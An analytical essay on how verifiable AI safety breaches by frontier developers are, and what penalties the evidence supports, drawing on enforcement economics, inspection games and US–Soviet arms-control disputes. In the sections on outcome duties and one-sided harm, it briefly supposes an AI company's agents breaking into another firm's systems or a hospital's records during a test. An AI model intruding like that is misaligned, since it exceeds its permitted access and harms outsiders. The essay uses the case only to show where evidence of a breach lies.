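# Which AI Safety Breaches Are Verifiable Enough to Punish

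## What makes a breach verifiable

An AI safety breach is a failure to meet a binding safety duty set by a law, a treaty or a company's own enforceable commitment. Most of these duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these companies by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Punishing a breach requires first establishing that it happened, and breaches vary greatly in how far an outsider can do that.

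Two breaches by the same company can differ in how easily outsiders can verify them. If a law requires the company to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk (California's SB 53 contains a duty of this kind), and it publishes nothing, anyone can check online. The same company may also have bound itself to test each new model for dangerous abilities, then test one carelessly in private, running too few trials on an outdated version of the model and spending a week on work that needed two months. Only a handful of employees would know, and if none of them talked, nobody else might ever find out.

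Breaches of most AI rules are probably hard to verify, more like a careless test than a missing document. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a range of verification problems, from a parent checking that a child has brushed their teeth to a government checking on a nuclear-armed rival, and places AI towards the nuclear end. Companies and states guard information that would help their competitors or enemies. Outside evaluators usually get only "black box" access, meaning they can put questions to a model and read its answers but cannot inspect its training data, algorithms or weights (the learned numbers that make up the model).

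Before the current laws existed, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that outsiders were often badly placed to judge whether a developer acted on its stated principles. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can show to be more or less likely. A claim can therefore be verifiable without being certain. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified.

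### Observability, concealability, distinguishability, attribution

Observability is how likely someone other than the violator is to obtain evidence of a breach, and how soon. It depends largely on how many people the breach involves. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a large AI project tends to employ hundreds of people who might notice a large violation. If a developer lies about a project that inspectors already know of, the potential witnesses are mainly the researchers on it, the managers who ordered the lie and any engineers who fooled the monitoring equipment. If the developer builds a secret data centre, the potential witnesses also include builders, chip and power suppliers, and finance and legal staff.

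Witnesses do not always come forward, though. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that 57 to 67% of the whistleblowers in its sample suffered retaliation, and that fear of retaliation discouraged them in over 40% of cases. The sample leaves out people who stayed silent, so these figures don't show how many breaches were never disclosed.

Concealability is how easily a violator can lower the chance that anyone finds the breach. It differs from poor observability, because a breach that is hard to see can still take a lot of work to hide. A state could muffle an underground nuclear test by setting it off inside a large cavity (cavity decoupling). According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), the state would then have to find suitable geology, build the cavity, contain the explosion and suppress the other signs. The company with the careless test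 only has to keep quiet.

How hard an AI breach is to hide is unsettled and may change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) allows for states spending billions of dollars to defeat verification. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, worry instead that if dangerous capabilities come to need less compute, more actors will be able to break a rule and enforcement will get harder. They use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold, or an equivalent measure, at which a policy stops working. Any judgement that a breach is hard to hide should therefore include a date.

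Distinguishability is how clearly the evidence separates a breach from lawful conduct that looks similar. In the early 1960s, seismographs could detect underground shaking, but seismologists could not always tell a nuclear test from an earthquake. An outsider can see a fermenter without knowing whether it is making beer, vaccines or biological agents. An outsider can also see a large cluster of AI chips without knowing whether its use breaks a rule, because one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes. Baker and colleagues note that it may also run work unrelated to AI.

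Attribution means showing which company, state or person is responsible. In 1979 analysts disagreed over whether a flash above the South Atlantic was a nuclear explosion and, if so, whose it was. A hospital may detect a plainly unlawful intrusion into its network within the hour, yet investigators may be able to trace it only to a rented server. Daley similarly treats a hidden cluster as a detection problem, and a training run split across several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution. Attribution is trivial for the careless private test once anyone hears of it, because there is only one possible culprit.

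### From a signal to a penalty

Verification means gathering evidence about compliance and judging whether it is good enough to act on. Monitoring is only the gathering of evidence, such as satellite images, power readings, incident reports and interviews. Enforcement is any consequence that follows. In *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft, a retired US State Department official who helped to run on-site inspections, uses "verification" only for the judgement. He adds that treaty inspectors do not make that judgement. They may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly because the verdict may need information from other sources, and partly because the rule makes their fieldwork less confrontational.

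The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* treats judgements about verification as essentially political. Analysts can refine the data, but some uncertainty will remain, and political leaders must decide whether an ambiguous activity matters. In 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Daley interprets each number as a measure of how much doubt that government would tolerate.

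How much doubt is tolerable in a finding of breach depends on the consequences of that finding. *Burden of Proof*, on the economics of legal evidence, describes the required strength of proof as dividing error between wrongly imposing liability and wrongly failing to impose it. A higher standard of proof leads to fewer false alarms, which are findings of breach against parties that complied, but it also lets more guilty companies escape. A mistaken warning burdens a compliant company with only a few letters, so a regulator can issue warnings on weaker evidence. A mistaken fine does far more harm, so fines need stronger proof.

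Inspections also differ from fines in that they produce evidence. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, studied legal systems that decide in steps, where each early decision is only whether to spend more to learn more, and liability need not be settled until the last step. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Multistage Adjudication*, concludes that the best rule for the early steps is qualitatively different from the rule for the last one, so a regulator cannot set the standard for an inspection just by slightly lowering the standard for a fine.

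Kaplow's examples come from American civil suits, where judges face what he calls a catch-22. If plaintiffs need strong evidence before they can see the defendant's files, good cases fail whenever that evidence exists only in those files. If an accusation alone is enough to get access, blameless defendants bear heavy costs. AI regulators face much the same problem, because the company holds the logs that would show a test was careless.

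Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to ambiguous findings about AI. The table below adds warnings and full penalties to those responses.

| Step | Evidence that can justify it | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification, or a warning | An anomaly without an explanation | Staff time, some embarrassment |
| Focused inspection of one site, team or project | An anomaly that the answer leaves open | Disruption |
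| More intrusive access, up to reading code | Doubt that survives an ordinary inspection | Exposure of trade secrets |
| Precautionary pause | Suspicion of a grave breach that may still be under way | Idle data centres, dearer by the day |
| Fine or sanction | Proof of the breach and of who committed it | A lasting loss for a party that did nothing wrong |

The pause fits this ladder badly because it can cost a company more than many fines would, yet the authority imposes it on suspicion. The justification is urgency, so a pause needs its own rules. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends a stated standard of evidence, a short time limit that only an independent body can extend, and a fast appeal. Even with these rules, a lower threshold for imposing a pause would catch more dangers but disrupt more safe work.

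Baker and colleagues also suggest penalizing ambiguous violations partially or with some probability, because a party could otherwise combine many of them into one large violation. That risk is real, but the policy would also penalize some compliant parties. Whether it is worthwhile depends on whether the added deterrence outweighs that harm.

A safe harbor encourages companies to supply evidence of their own breaches by reducing or removing the penalty for those that meet stated conditions. Under the version in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a company qualifies if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. This may be one of the few ways to get a company to report breaches that only insiders can see.

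### Conduct, disclosure and outcome duties

The wording of a duty also determines where the evidence of a breach will be. A conduct duty requires certain behaviour, such as testing a model before release or guarding its weights. Evidence of a breach is in logs, messages and staff's memories, nearly all of it inside the company. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish something or notify someone. An outcome duty forbids a result, such as the theft of a model's weights or an AI agent's intrusion into another firm's computers. Outcomes often leave evidence outside the company, but it appears only when the damage occurs, and someone still has to show that the company caused the damage.

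A breach of a disclosure duty is easy to verify when the law sets a deadline for a document, because the document's absence proves the breach. Checking whether the document is true takes the same inside evidence as checking compliance with a conduct duty. Failures to report incidents are harder still to verify, because a company that files no report has broken the law only if an incident occurred, and outsiders can't tell from the missing report whether one did.

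Treaty drafters can make breaches easier to verify by choosing which duties to impose. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, for example, bans nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, and Ifft notes that even clear signs of preparation are not grounds for requesting an inspection. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors can check a cap on how much computing power a country owns just by confirming that it has no large undeclared clusters, while checking a rule on how the country uses its chips requires information about the work itself. They also note that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate with verification as a procedural violation. A country that refused in order to hide its conduct would then commit a breach that others could see.

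Focusing on verifiability risks regulating whatever is easy to count. Baker and colleagues point out that proving a developer stayed under a given number of training operations does not show that the limit reduces the danger.

### One-sided harm

The evidence for a breach also depends on who gets hurt. One-sided harm falls on outsiders who took no part in the activity and gain nothing from it. Suppose an AI company's agents break into a hospital's records during a test. The hospital has its own logs and owes the company no loyalty, so it can serve as a witness, which the careless private test lacks. Some victims, however, keep quiet to protect their reputation.

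One-sided harm also bears on what the company owes. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, proposed a "paradigm of reciprocity" for accident law, based on the risks the parties impose on each other. Two drivers on the same road endanger each other about equally, but the company and the hospital do not. As Fletcher (1986) later summarised the principle, an injurer should be liable only if the injury results from a nonreciprocal risk and there was no excuse for imposing it.

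Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no compelling moral reason behind this. He gives priority to how far each party could have avoided the risk and to who benefits from the activity. The disagreement hardly matters for the hospital, which gained nothing and had little chance to prevent a test it knew nothing about. It would matter more for a paying customer of the same company. But both writers are discussing compensation, and a duty to compensate is a weaker conclusion than a case for punishment.

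### Six questions for every case

The same questions apply to any breach, from a late document to a secret training run:

1. Who can see the breach?
2. Can they tell it from lawful conduct?
3. What does hiding it cost?
4. Does anyone find it before the damage occurs?
5. Can investigators attribute it?
6. What penalty does the evidence support?

Timing is a separate question because good evidence can come too late to prevent anything. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" when it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. Daley applies the same idea to AI. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they are too late to stop it. A fine may still be possible, and it may deter the next developer.

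The sixth question also depends on who can punish the violator. A state can fine a company within its jurisdiction, and its courts can make the company pay. No authority has the same power over states. The UN Security Council comes closest, since it can act on threats to international peace, but Ifft notes that the decisions of other treaty bodies do not bind their member states. A state that catches another cheating must largely act for itself, by complaining, changing its own forces to offset the other side's gain or, in the extreme, leaving the treaty. Evidence strong enough to fine a company may therefore lead only to a complaint when the violator is a state. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that success in resolving such complaints often depended on political rather than technical considerations.

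## How detection, false alarms and concealment limit penalties

A company that is considering a breach has to compare what it can expect from breaking the rule with what it can expect from keeping it. Let G be the gain from the breach, such as the money saved by skipping two months of tests, and let H be the cost of hiding it. The authority punishes a violator with probability p and, by mistake, a compliant company with probability q. The penalty is F. On average a violator ends up with G − H − pF and a compliant company with −qF, so compliance pays when

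(p − q)F > G − H.

A penalty deters only to the extent that breaking the rule makes punishment more likely. If a company is equally likely to be punished whether or not it breaks the rule, no fine gives it a reason to comply.

The probability p is the chance that a breach leads to a paid penalty, so it depends on every step in between. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone outside notices a careless test, a 50% chance that the evidence distinguishes it from a lawful one, and a 40% chance that the authority then wins its case. Multiplying these gives a p of only 0.1.

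For a breach with G − H of $200 million and q of 0.05, the fine has to exceed about $444 million if the authority punishes half of all violators, and $4 billion if it punishes one in ten.

| Chance of punishing a violator (p) | Fine needed with no false alarms | Fine needed with q = 0.05 | Average loss of a compliant company at that fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $250 million | $267 million | $13 million |
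| 0.5 | $400 million | $444 million | $22 million |
| 0.1 | $2 billion | $4 billion | $200 million |
| 0.06 | $3.3 billion | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| 0.05 | $4 billion | No fine is enough | – |

False alarms barely raise the necessary fine when detection is good, but they double it when the detection probability p is 0.1. Cutting the false-alarm rate q by one percentage point lowers the necessary fine by the same amount as raising p by one point, and it may be easier.

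The condition assumes that the company knows these probabilities and cares only about the average result. F can include lost customers, and a manager's scruples can be counted as a reduction in G.

### Rare detection and heavy fines

Detection takes inspectors, investigators and courts, while a fine only moves money from one party to another. Lowering p and raising F to compensate can therefore save resources. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) worked out when this is the best policy. His model adds the net harm from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishments, then finds the p and F that minimise the total.

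If offenders respond only to the average penalty, pF (the probability of punishment times the fine), halving p and doubling F leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves money on enforcement. The same step can be repeated, so the best p is as close to zero as possible, with a fine high enough to compensate. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a small chance of ruin deters them more than frequent small fines with the same average.

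False alarms can make this trade worse, depending on why p is low. If the authority inspects fewer companies, p and q fall in proportion, so doubling F still makes up for halving p. If breaches become harder to detect, only p falls. With q at 0.05, a fall in p from 0.5 to 0.25 then more than doubles the necessary fine, from $444 million to $1 billion.

Becker saw some of the limits himself. Judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very harsh, so a higher F can make convictions harder to get. A society may also object to ruining the few offenders it catches while the rest go unpunished. He cited studies of seven felonies across American states in which the probability of punishment usually had a larger effect than its severity. In his model, that pattern means that offenders like risk, so the best p is no longer close to zero. But the felonies, such as burglary and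 car theft, are a poor guide to how companies behave.

### What stops the fine from rising

The most obvious limit on a fine is what the violator can pay. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Optimal use of fines and imprisonment*, credit Becker with the result that the best fine on a risk-neutral offender equals the offender's entire wealth. A larger fine can't be collected in full, so the authority has to improve detection instead. If a company can pay at most $1 billion, and the other numbers stay as above, the authority must punish at least a quarter of violators. A legal cap on fines, such as the one in SB 53, works the same way. If the cap is lower than G − H, the breach stays profitable even with perfect detection and no false alarms.

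A fine of $4 billion is also hard to defend as a penalty for one careless test, because most of that sum makes up for violators who were not caught and has little to do with how bad this breach was. In *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, Friedman (1981) compared setting the expected punishment equal to the damage done with setting it high enough to deter. He showed that both are special cases of a more general rule that also counts the cost of changing the level of punishment. Under that rule, the expected punishment may be higher or lower than the damage.

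Proportionate penalties also leave room to punish concealment more heavily than the original breach. If skipping a test already carries the largest possible fine, a company that has skipped one can forge the results without risking a larger fine.

If the fine is $4 billion and a compliant company has a 5% chance of being punished by mistake (q = 0.05), the company loses $200 million on average, as much as it would have earned from the breach. Some companies would rather leave the jurisdiction than accept that risk, and a state facing similar odds would refuse to join a treaty.

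This puts an upper limit on F that depends on how much a party values staying in. Call that value B, after ordinary compliance costs. The party stays only if qF is less than B, so F has to be below B/q. To deter, F also has to be above (G − H)/(p − q). Some fine satisfies both only if

p/q > 1 + (G − H)/B.

If staying is worth $100 million to a company and G − H is still $200 million, p has to be more than three times q. Otherwise, every fine is either too small to deter the company or large enough to drive it out. The value of staying matters as much as the quality of the evidence, so the same monitoring system might support heavy fines on a developer with most of its customers in one country but not on one that can easily move.

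Companies that stay may also give up lawful work that resembles a breach. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, argues that avoiding a prohibited act always requires some sacrifice, and that people may forgo a great deal of productive activity even though this loss is hard to observe. For instance, a developer might cancel a permitted experiment because its computing pattern could set off an alarm, and heavier fines give it more reason to do so.

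### How a larger fine can buy more concealment

So far p has been fixed, but a violator can often spend resources to lower it. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, complained that the theory of enforcement treated the state's detection efforts as decisive and largely ignored what offenders do to avoid getting caught, which in practice is half of the problem. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, had already modeled avoidance formally and found that, because it uses up resources, setting fines as high as possible is not necessarily the best policy.

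Each percentage point that a company takes off p, its probability of being fined, cuts its expected fines by one per cent of the fine, F. Doubling the fine doubles that saving without changing the cost of concealment. A company will keep spending on concealment until an extra dollar saves only a dollar in expected fines, so a larger fine leads it to spend more.

Suppose the breach is worth $200 million before the cost of hiding it, q is 0.05, and p is 0.5 for a company that doesn't hide the breach. For $50 million, the company can route the work through a subsidiary and lower p to 0.2. This cuts the expected fine by 0.3F, so hiding is worthwhile once the fine F exceeds about $167 million.

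- At a fine of $150 million, the company commits the breach openly, and the authority punishes it half the time.
- At a fine of $500 million, the company hides the breach, and the authority punishes it only one time in five.
- Only above $1 billion does the company comply.

If the company could not hide, any fine above $444 million would have deterred the breach. Because it can hide, raising the fine from $150 million to $500 million prevents no breaches. Instead, the company wastes $50 million on hiding, and the authority knows less about what the company is doing. For AI safety, that loss of information may be the greatest harm, because an authority cannot stop a dangerous training run it never hears of.

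If a company can hide a breach well enough, the size of the fine stops mattering. Suppose spending $150 million on concealment would lower p to 0.05, the same as q. The company would still gain $50 million from the breach, whatever the fine.

One response to concealment is to punish it directly, as penalties for obstruction of justice and perjury do. Corporate scandals had renewed interest in these penalties when Sanchirico wrote. Such a penalty has to meet the same condition as any other, with its own p, so it does little against a company that can also hide the obstruction. It works best where concealment leaves a clear trace, such as a gap in test logs that the law requires companies to keep. Safe harbors are another response, since they make hiding less attractive by comparison.

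### What an alarm proves

Even if q is small, as the deterrence condition assumes, most of the companies the authority punishes can still be innocent. Whether they are depends on how common breaches are. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much the frequency of breaches matters.

Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 5% cheat. A monitoring system raises an alarm on 80% of the cheats and on 5% of the companies that comply. Of the 50 cheats, 40 set off an alarm. Of the 950 others, about 47.5 do. So the chance that an alarm is right is

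40 / (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46%.

If the false alarm rate drops to 0.5%, only 4.75 compliant companies set off an alarm on average, and the chance that an alarm is correct rises to about 89%. Better detection helps far less. If a system caught every cheat but still had a 5% false alarm rate, only 51% of its alarms would be correct.

As cheating becomes rarer, a larger share of alarms are false. If 1% of companies cheat, about 14% of the original system's alarms are correct. If every company complied, every alarm would be false, so a regulator that has deterred nearly all breaches should expect most of its alarms to be mistaken.

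A system of fines can therefore deter breaches and still be unfair. If the authority fined every company that set off the original alarm, p would be 0.8 and q would be 0.05, and a fine of about $267 million would deter a breach worth $200 million. But if 5% of companies cheated anyway, more than half of the companies it fined would be innocent.

Requiring a second alarm, from a system with the same error rates but independent errors, makes it much less likely that a compliant company is fined. Both alarms go off for 64% of cheats and 0.25% of compliant companies. About 93% of the companies that set off both are guilty, and the fine needed for deterrence rises only to about $314 million. This is another reason to answer a first alarm with an inspection rather than a fine.

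A second detection method helps much only if its errors are independent of the first's. If a permitted scientific simulation draws power in the same pattern as a forbidden training run, it may trigger false alarms from both a power meter and a thermal satellite image, and the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

Nobody has recorded how often frontier AI developers breach their duties, so any claim about how likely an alarm is to indicate a real breach depends on an assumed breach rate.

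### The inspection game

Inspectors also respond to what companies do. Game theorists have studied this interaction since the 1960s, beginning with arms control and disarmament (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995). The simplest model has one company and one inspector, who choose at the same time.

The company gains b from a breach if nobody inspects, and loses F if the inspector catches it. The inspector loses c by inspecting, and loses L if a breach goes unnoticed. Each cell below gives the company's result and then the inspector's.

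| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Violate** | −F, −c | b, −L |
| **Comply** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

F here is the company's net loss after a caught breach. If the company keeps a $200 million gain and pays an $800 million fine, F is $600 million.

No pair of fixed choices is stable as long as a missed breach is worse for the inspector than the expense of an inspection. If the inspector always inspects, the company complies. The inspector then has no reason to keep paying for inspections and stops, so the company violates, and the inspector starts again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by switching.

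Let x be the inspection rate. The company is indifferent when its average result from violating equals the zero it gets from complying:

(1 − x)b − xF = 0, so x = b/(b + F).

Let y be the violation rate. The inspector is indifferent when an inspection costs as much as the average loss from skipping it:

c = yL, so y = c/L.

With b at $200 million and F at $600 million, the inspector inspects 25% of the time. If an inspection costs $5 million (c) and a missed breach costs the inspector $100 million (L), the company violates 5% of the time. Tripling F to $1.8 billion lowers the inspection rate to 10% but leaves the violation rate at 5%, because the violation rate is c/L, which doesn't depend on F.

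The political scientist George Tsebelis made this result well known. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, accused Becker and other economists of a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", treating a rational opponent as if it were the weather. Police, unlike the weather, react to what people do. A heavier fine may reduce speeding for a while, but the police then find fewer speeders and cut their patrols, and the speeding returns. Tsebelis applied the same reasoning to regulated industries and to economic sanctions between states. He also showed that rewards for good behaviour fail for the same reason.

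Reducing violations in this game requires changing the inspector's incentives. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the violation rate, and so does doubling the inspector's loss from a missed breach. Secure remote access to test logs could make an AI regulator's checks cheaper, and a public inquiry after every missed breach could increase the regulator's loss.

Tsebelis looked for support in studies of crime. Some found that heavier penalties were associated with less crime and others found the opposite, and a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the evidence was too weak to confirm a deterrent effect. This evidence only weakly supports his theorem that the effect is zero, because noisy data would look much the same if heavier penalties had a moderate effect.

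### Assumptions behind the result

The result holds only if both sides have the circular preferences described above. Tsebelis notes that companies may instead violate whatever the inspector does and take their chances in court, which produces a stable outcome with constant violations. The inspector must also be free to change the inspection rate at any time. A regulator with a fixed budget and a legal duty to spend it on inspections would not cut back when violations fell.

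The inspector's payoffs matter just as much. In the table, the inspector gains nothing from the fine, but *Inspection and crime prevention* describes a version in which the inspector receives it.

The payoffs in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) imply a violation rate of c/(L + F) when every inspection succeeds, so a larger fine, F, reduces violations. With the numbers above and a fine of $600 million, the rate would fall from 5% to about 0.7%. But an inspector funded by fines has a reason to report breaches that did not happen.

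The simple game also assumes that an inspection always finds the breach. *Inspection and crime prevention* lets an inspection succeed only with probability λ. If the inspector again earns nothing from fines, adding λ to the game above changes the inspection rate to b/(λ(b + F)) and the violation rate to c/(λL). If an inspection finds a breach half the time, both rates double, to 50% and 10%. If it finds one only a fifth of the time, the required inspection rate is 125%, which is impossible, so the company violates even if the inspector comes every time. A larger F does help in this case, because it can bring the required rate below 100%.

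### Announcing the inspection rate and keeping to it

An inspector can avoid this result by publicly committing to an inspection rate before the company acts. Suppose it commits to inspecting 26% of the time, just above the 25% at which the company is indifferent between complying and violating. The company now does better by complying, and it cannot count on the inspector to inspect less later. Violations fall from 5% to zero, and the inspector's average cost from inspections and missed breaches falls from $5 million to about $1.3 million.

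*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general proof that an inspector who can commit to an inspection rate should choose the same rate as in the original equilibrium, and that the company then complies. Von Stengel credits the idea to work by Michael Maschler in 1966. A larger fine is useful again under this arrangement because it lowers the rate the inspector has to announce. If F is $1.8 billion, a rate slightly above 10% is enough.

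Tsebelis claimed that his equations also hold when the police choose their patrol rate first. He argued that if they patrolled more than the equilibrium rate, the public would stop violating, and the police would then want to cut back. But an inspector who has committed to a rate cannot cut back, so von Stengel's proof is the better guide here. Tsebelis's result applies to inspectors who can quietly change their rate later.

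*Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the inspection procedure leads the inspected party to behave legally even when false alarms are possible. False alarms do increase the number of inspections needed. If each inspection has an 80% chance of finding a breach and a 5% chance of wrongly condemning a compliant company, the announced inspection rate in the example has to rise from 25% to about 33%.

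The hard part is making the commitment to inspect believable. Once every company complies, each inspection costs money and finds nothing, and a finance ministry will ask why inspections should continue. Von Stengel describes the inspector using a roulette wheel or another random device whose odds the company can verify. A law could require a public draw every month and fund the inspections several years ahead.

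A fixed quota of inspections is riskier if companies can count the visits. In von Stengel's model with two periods, one available inspection, and a penalty equal to the gain from a breach, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability one third. The company complies while the inspection is still available, but if the inspector uses it in the first period, the company can violate safely in the second. Separate random draws for each period avoid this problem, provided there is enough money for an unlucky run of inspections. The draws also require a list of sites, so an announced inspection rate does not cover a data centre the inspector doesn't know about.

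## What arms control disputes show about punishing cheating

Governments that accuse each other of breaking arms treaties rarely agree on the chance of catching a violator, which is a known number in the models above. Even a proven violation may bring no penalty. Five disputes between Washington and Moscow, spanning half a century, show where these difficulties arise. In the first, the two sides had no treaty yet and argued over how much checking one would need.

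### Three inspections or seven

A ban on all nuclear tests had to cover underground explosions, which seismographs alone could not reliably tell from earthquakes. In 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to assess whether anyone could police such a ban. They concluded that 160 to 170 staffed posts on land and ten ships, backed by inspections, could identify explosions as small as one to five kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, American delegates soon presented new data that cast doubt on this conclusion. The smallest event that seismologists could classify was about twice as large as they had thought, and a bomb fired in a huge underground cavity might produce a signal 100 times weaker. Soviet delegates dismissed the findings as an attempt to prevent agreement.

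The two sides were left arguing over how many sites of suspicious tremors foreign inspectors could visit each year. The United States lowered its demand from about 20 to a range of 12 to 20, and then to eight to ten. The Soviet Union offered three at most, and at times none. In late 1962 Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, discussed the number informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that the Soviet side apparently came away believing that the United States would accept two to four. Dean and his aide insisted that he had said eight to ten.

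Khrushchev accepted the supposed offer, and Kennedy had to correct him. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy offered safeguards to keep inspectors from spying on their way to a site. But he would not limit inspections to earthquake zones, because an unexplained tremor anywhere else would be highly suspicious.

By February 1963 the American demand had fallen to seven inspections a year. A press report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes a Western offer of 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Some participants thought five was the logical compromise, but in the National Academies' account, neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev apparently felt secure enough at home to propose it. Kennedy faced opposition from the military, the weapons laboratories and Congress, and Khrushchev told Western visitors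 that he had used up his political credit by agreeing to three. In July Khrushchev withdrew that offer, claiming that the West would use the inspections for espionage. The treaty that followed left underground tests legal and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor with its own equipment.

A compromise on the number of inspections might not have saved the wider ban. The two sides also disagreed over how many automatic seismic stations to place on Soviet soil, and they had not settled what inspectors could do. In the talks of the late 1970s, American officials gave up on mandatory inspection quotas. They reasoned that a state that had tested would never admit inspectors, so a refusal would itself count as evidence. The draft treaty of that period let any party request an inspection and required the other to agree or explain its refusal.

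### Soviet tests near the 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground weapon tests at or below 150 kilotons. *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* divides the monitoring of such a limit into three steps: detecting an event, identifying it as an explosion, and estimating its yield. The first two steps were easy at 150 kilotons, but American experts disagreed about the third for more than a decade.

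Seismologists estimate the yield, Y, from the magnitude of the shaking, m. A common formula is

m = a + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where a depends on the rock that the waves pass through. The rock under the Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan carried seismic waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada. Suppose this made a larger by 0.3. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A lawful test of 120 kilotons would look like one of 300.

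The Carter administration began correcting for this difference in geology in 1977. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) portrays the correction as a way to avoid challenging Moscow. The corrected estimates put tests that had looked like 300 kilotons within the legal limit, but within a year Soviet tests again appeared to be twice the limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, argued instead that American estimates still failed to account properly for the geology, which led to incorrect claims of cheating.

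Random error also meant that, even in the late 1980s, an estimate of 150 kilotons could reflect a true yield anywhere from 75 to 300, at 95% confidence. If a country tested exactly at the 150-kiloton limit, half of its tests would appear to exceed it. A cautious accuser could wait for an estimate above 300. A lawful test at the limit would produce one only about 2.5% of the time, but over 20 such tests the chance of at least one would still be about 40%. This rule would also miss half of the tests with a true yield of 300. Averaging many tests reduces random error, but it cannot correct a wrong value of a, which shifts every estimate in the same direction.

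The negotiators had foreseen some of this and agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed to exchange geological data and the results of two calibration explosions at each test site, but only on ratification, and the United States had not ratified the treaty by January 1984. That month, the Reagan administration nonetheless told Congress that several Soviet tests were a likely violation.

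The accusation led to a renegotiation rather than a penalty. Moscow at first refused to reopen the treaty, and new talks began only in November 1987. American officials favoured CORRTEX, which measures how fast an explosion's shock wave crushes a cable buried nearby. *Test ban compliance* presents it as the alternative to remote seismology, whose yield estimates were not accurate enough. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site. The Senate Intelligence Committee records that Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols on 1 June 1990.

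Van der Vink and Paine credit these negotiations with changing attitudes to Soviet compliance. They accuse test ban opponents of misrepresenting the uncertainty in American monitoring and then treating it as a fatal flaw of seismology. If they and the geologists are right, punishing the Soviet Union in 1984 would have meant punishing a country that had complied.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could also help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 750 kilometres from the Mongolian border and facing across Soviet territory.

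Nobody could deny that the radar existed or where it stood. Moscow disputed only its purpose, claiming it would track objects in space, as the treaty allowed. American analysts replied that it looked almost identical to radars that Moscow acknowledged were early-warning stations. The Reagan administration called the radar a violation, and American officials refused to conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons while it stood.

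In 1987 Soviet officials let a group of US congressmen walk around the unfinished site. Two years later the Soviet government agreed to dismantle the radar, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze publicly admitted that it violated the treaty. The admission came six years after the satellites had made the radar impossible to hide, and only under a new Soviet leadership that wanted further agreements.

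### The hidden biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also produced vaccines and medicines and employed tens of thousands of people.

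The strongest early sign of a Soviet biological weapons program was an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, which killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but anthrax also occurs naturally, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Satellite photographs could show the laboratories but not what their staff were growing.

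In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. Britain and the United States first raised it with the Soviet government in private. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, 13 years after the anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk.

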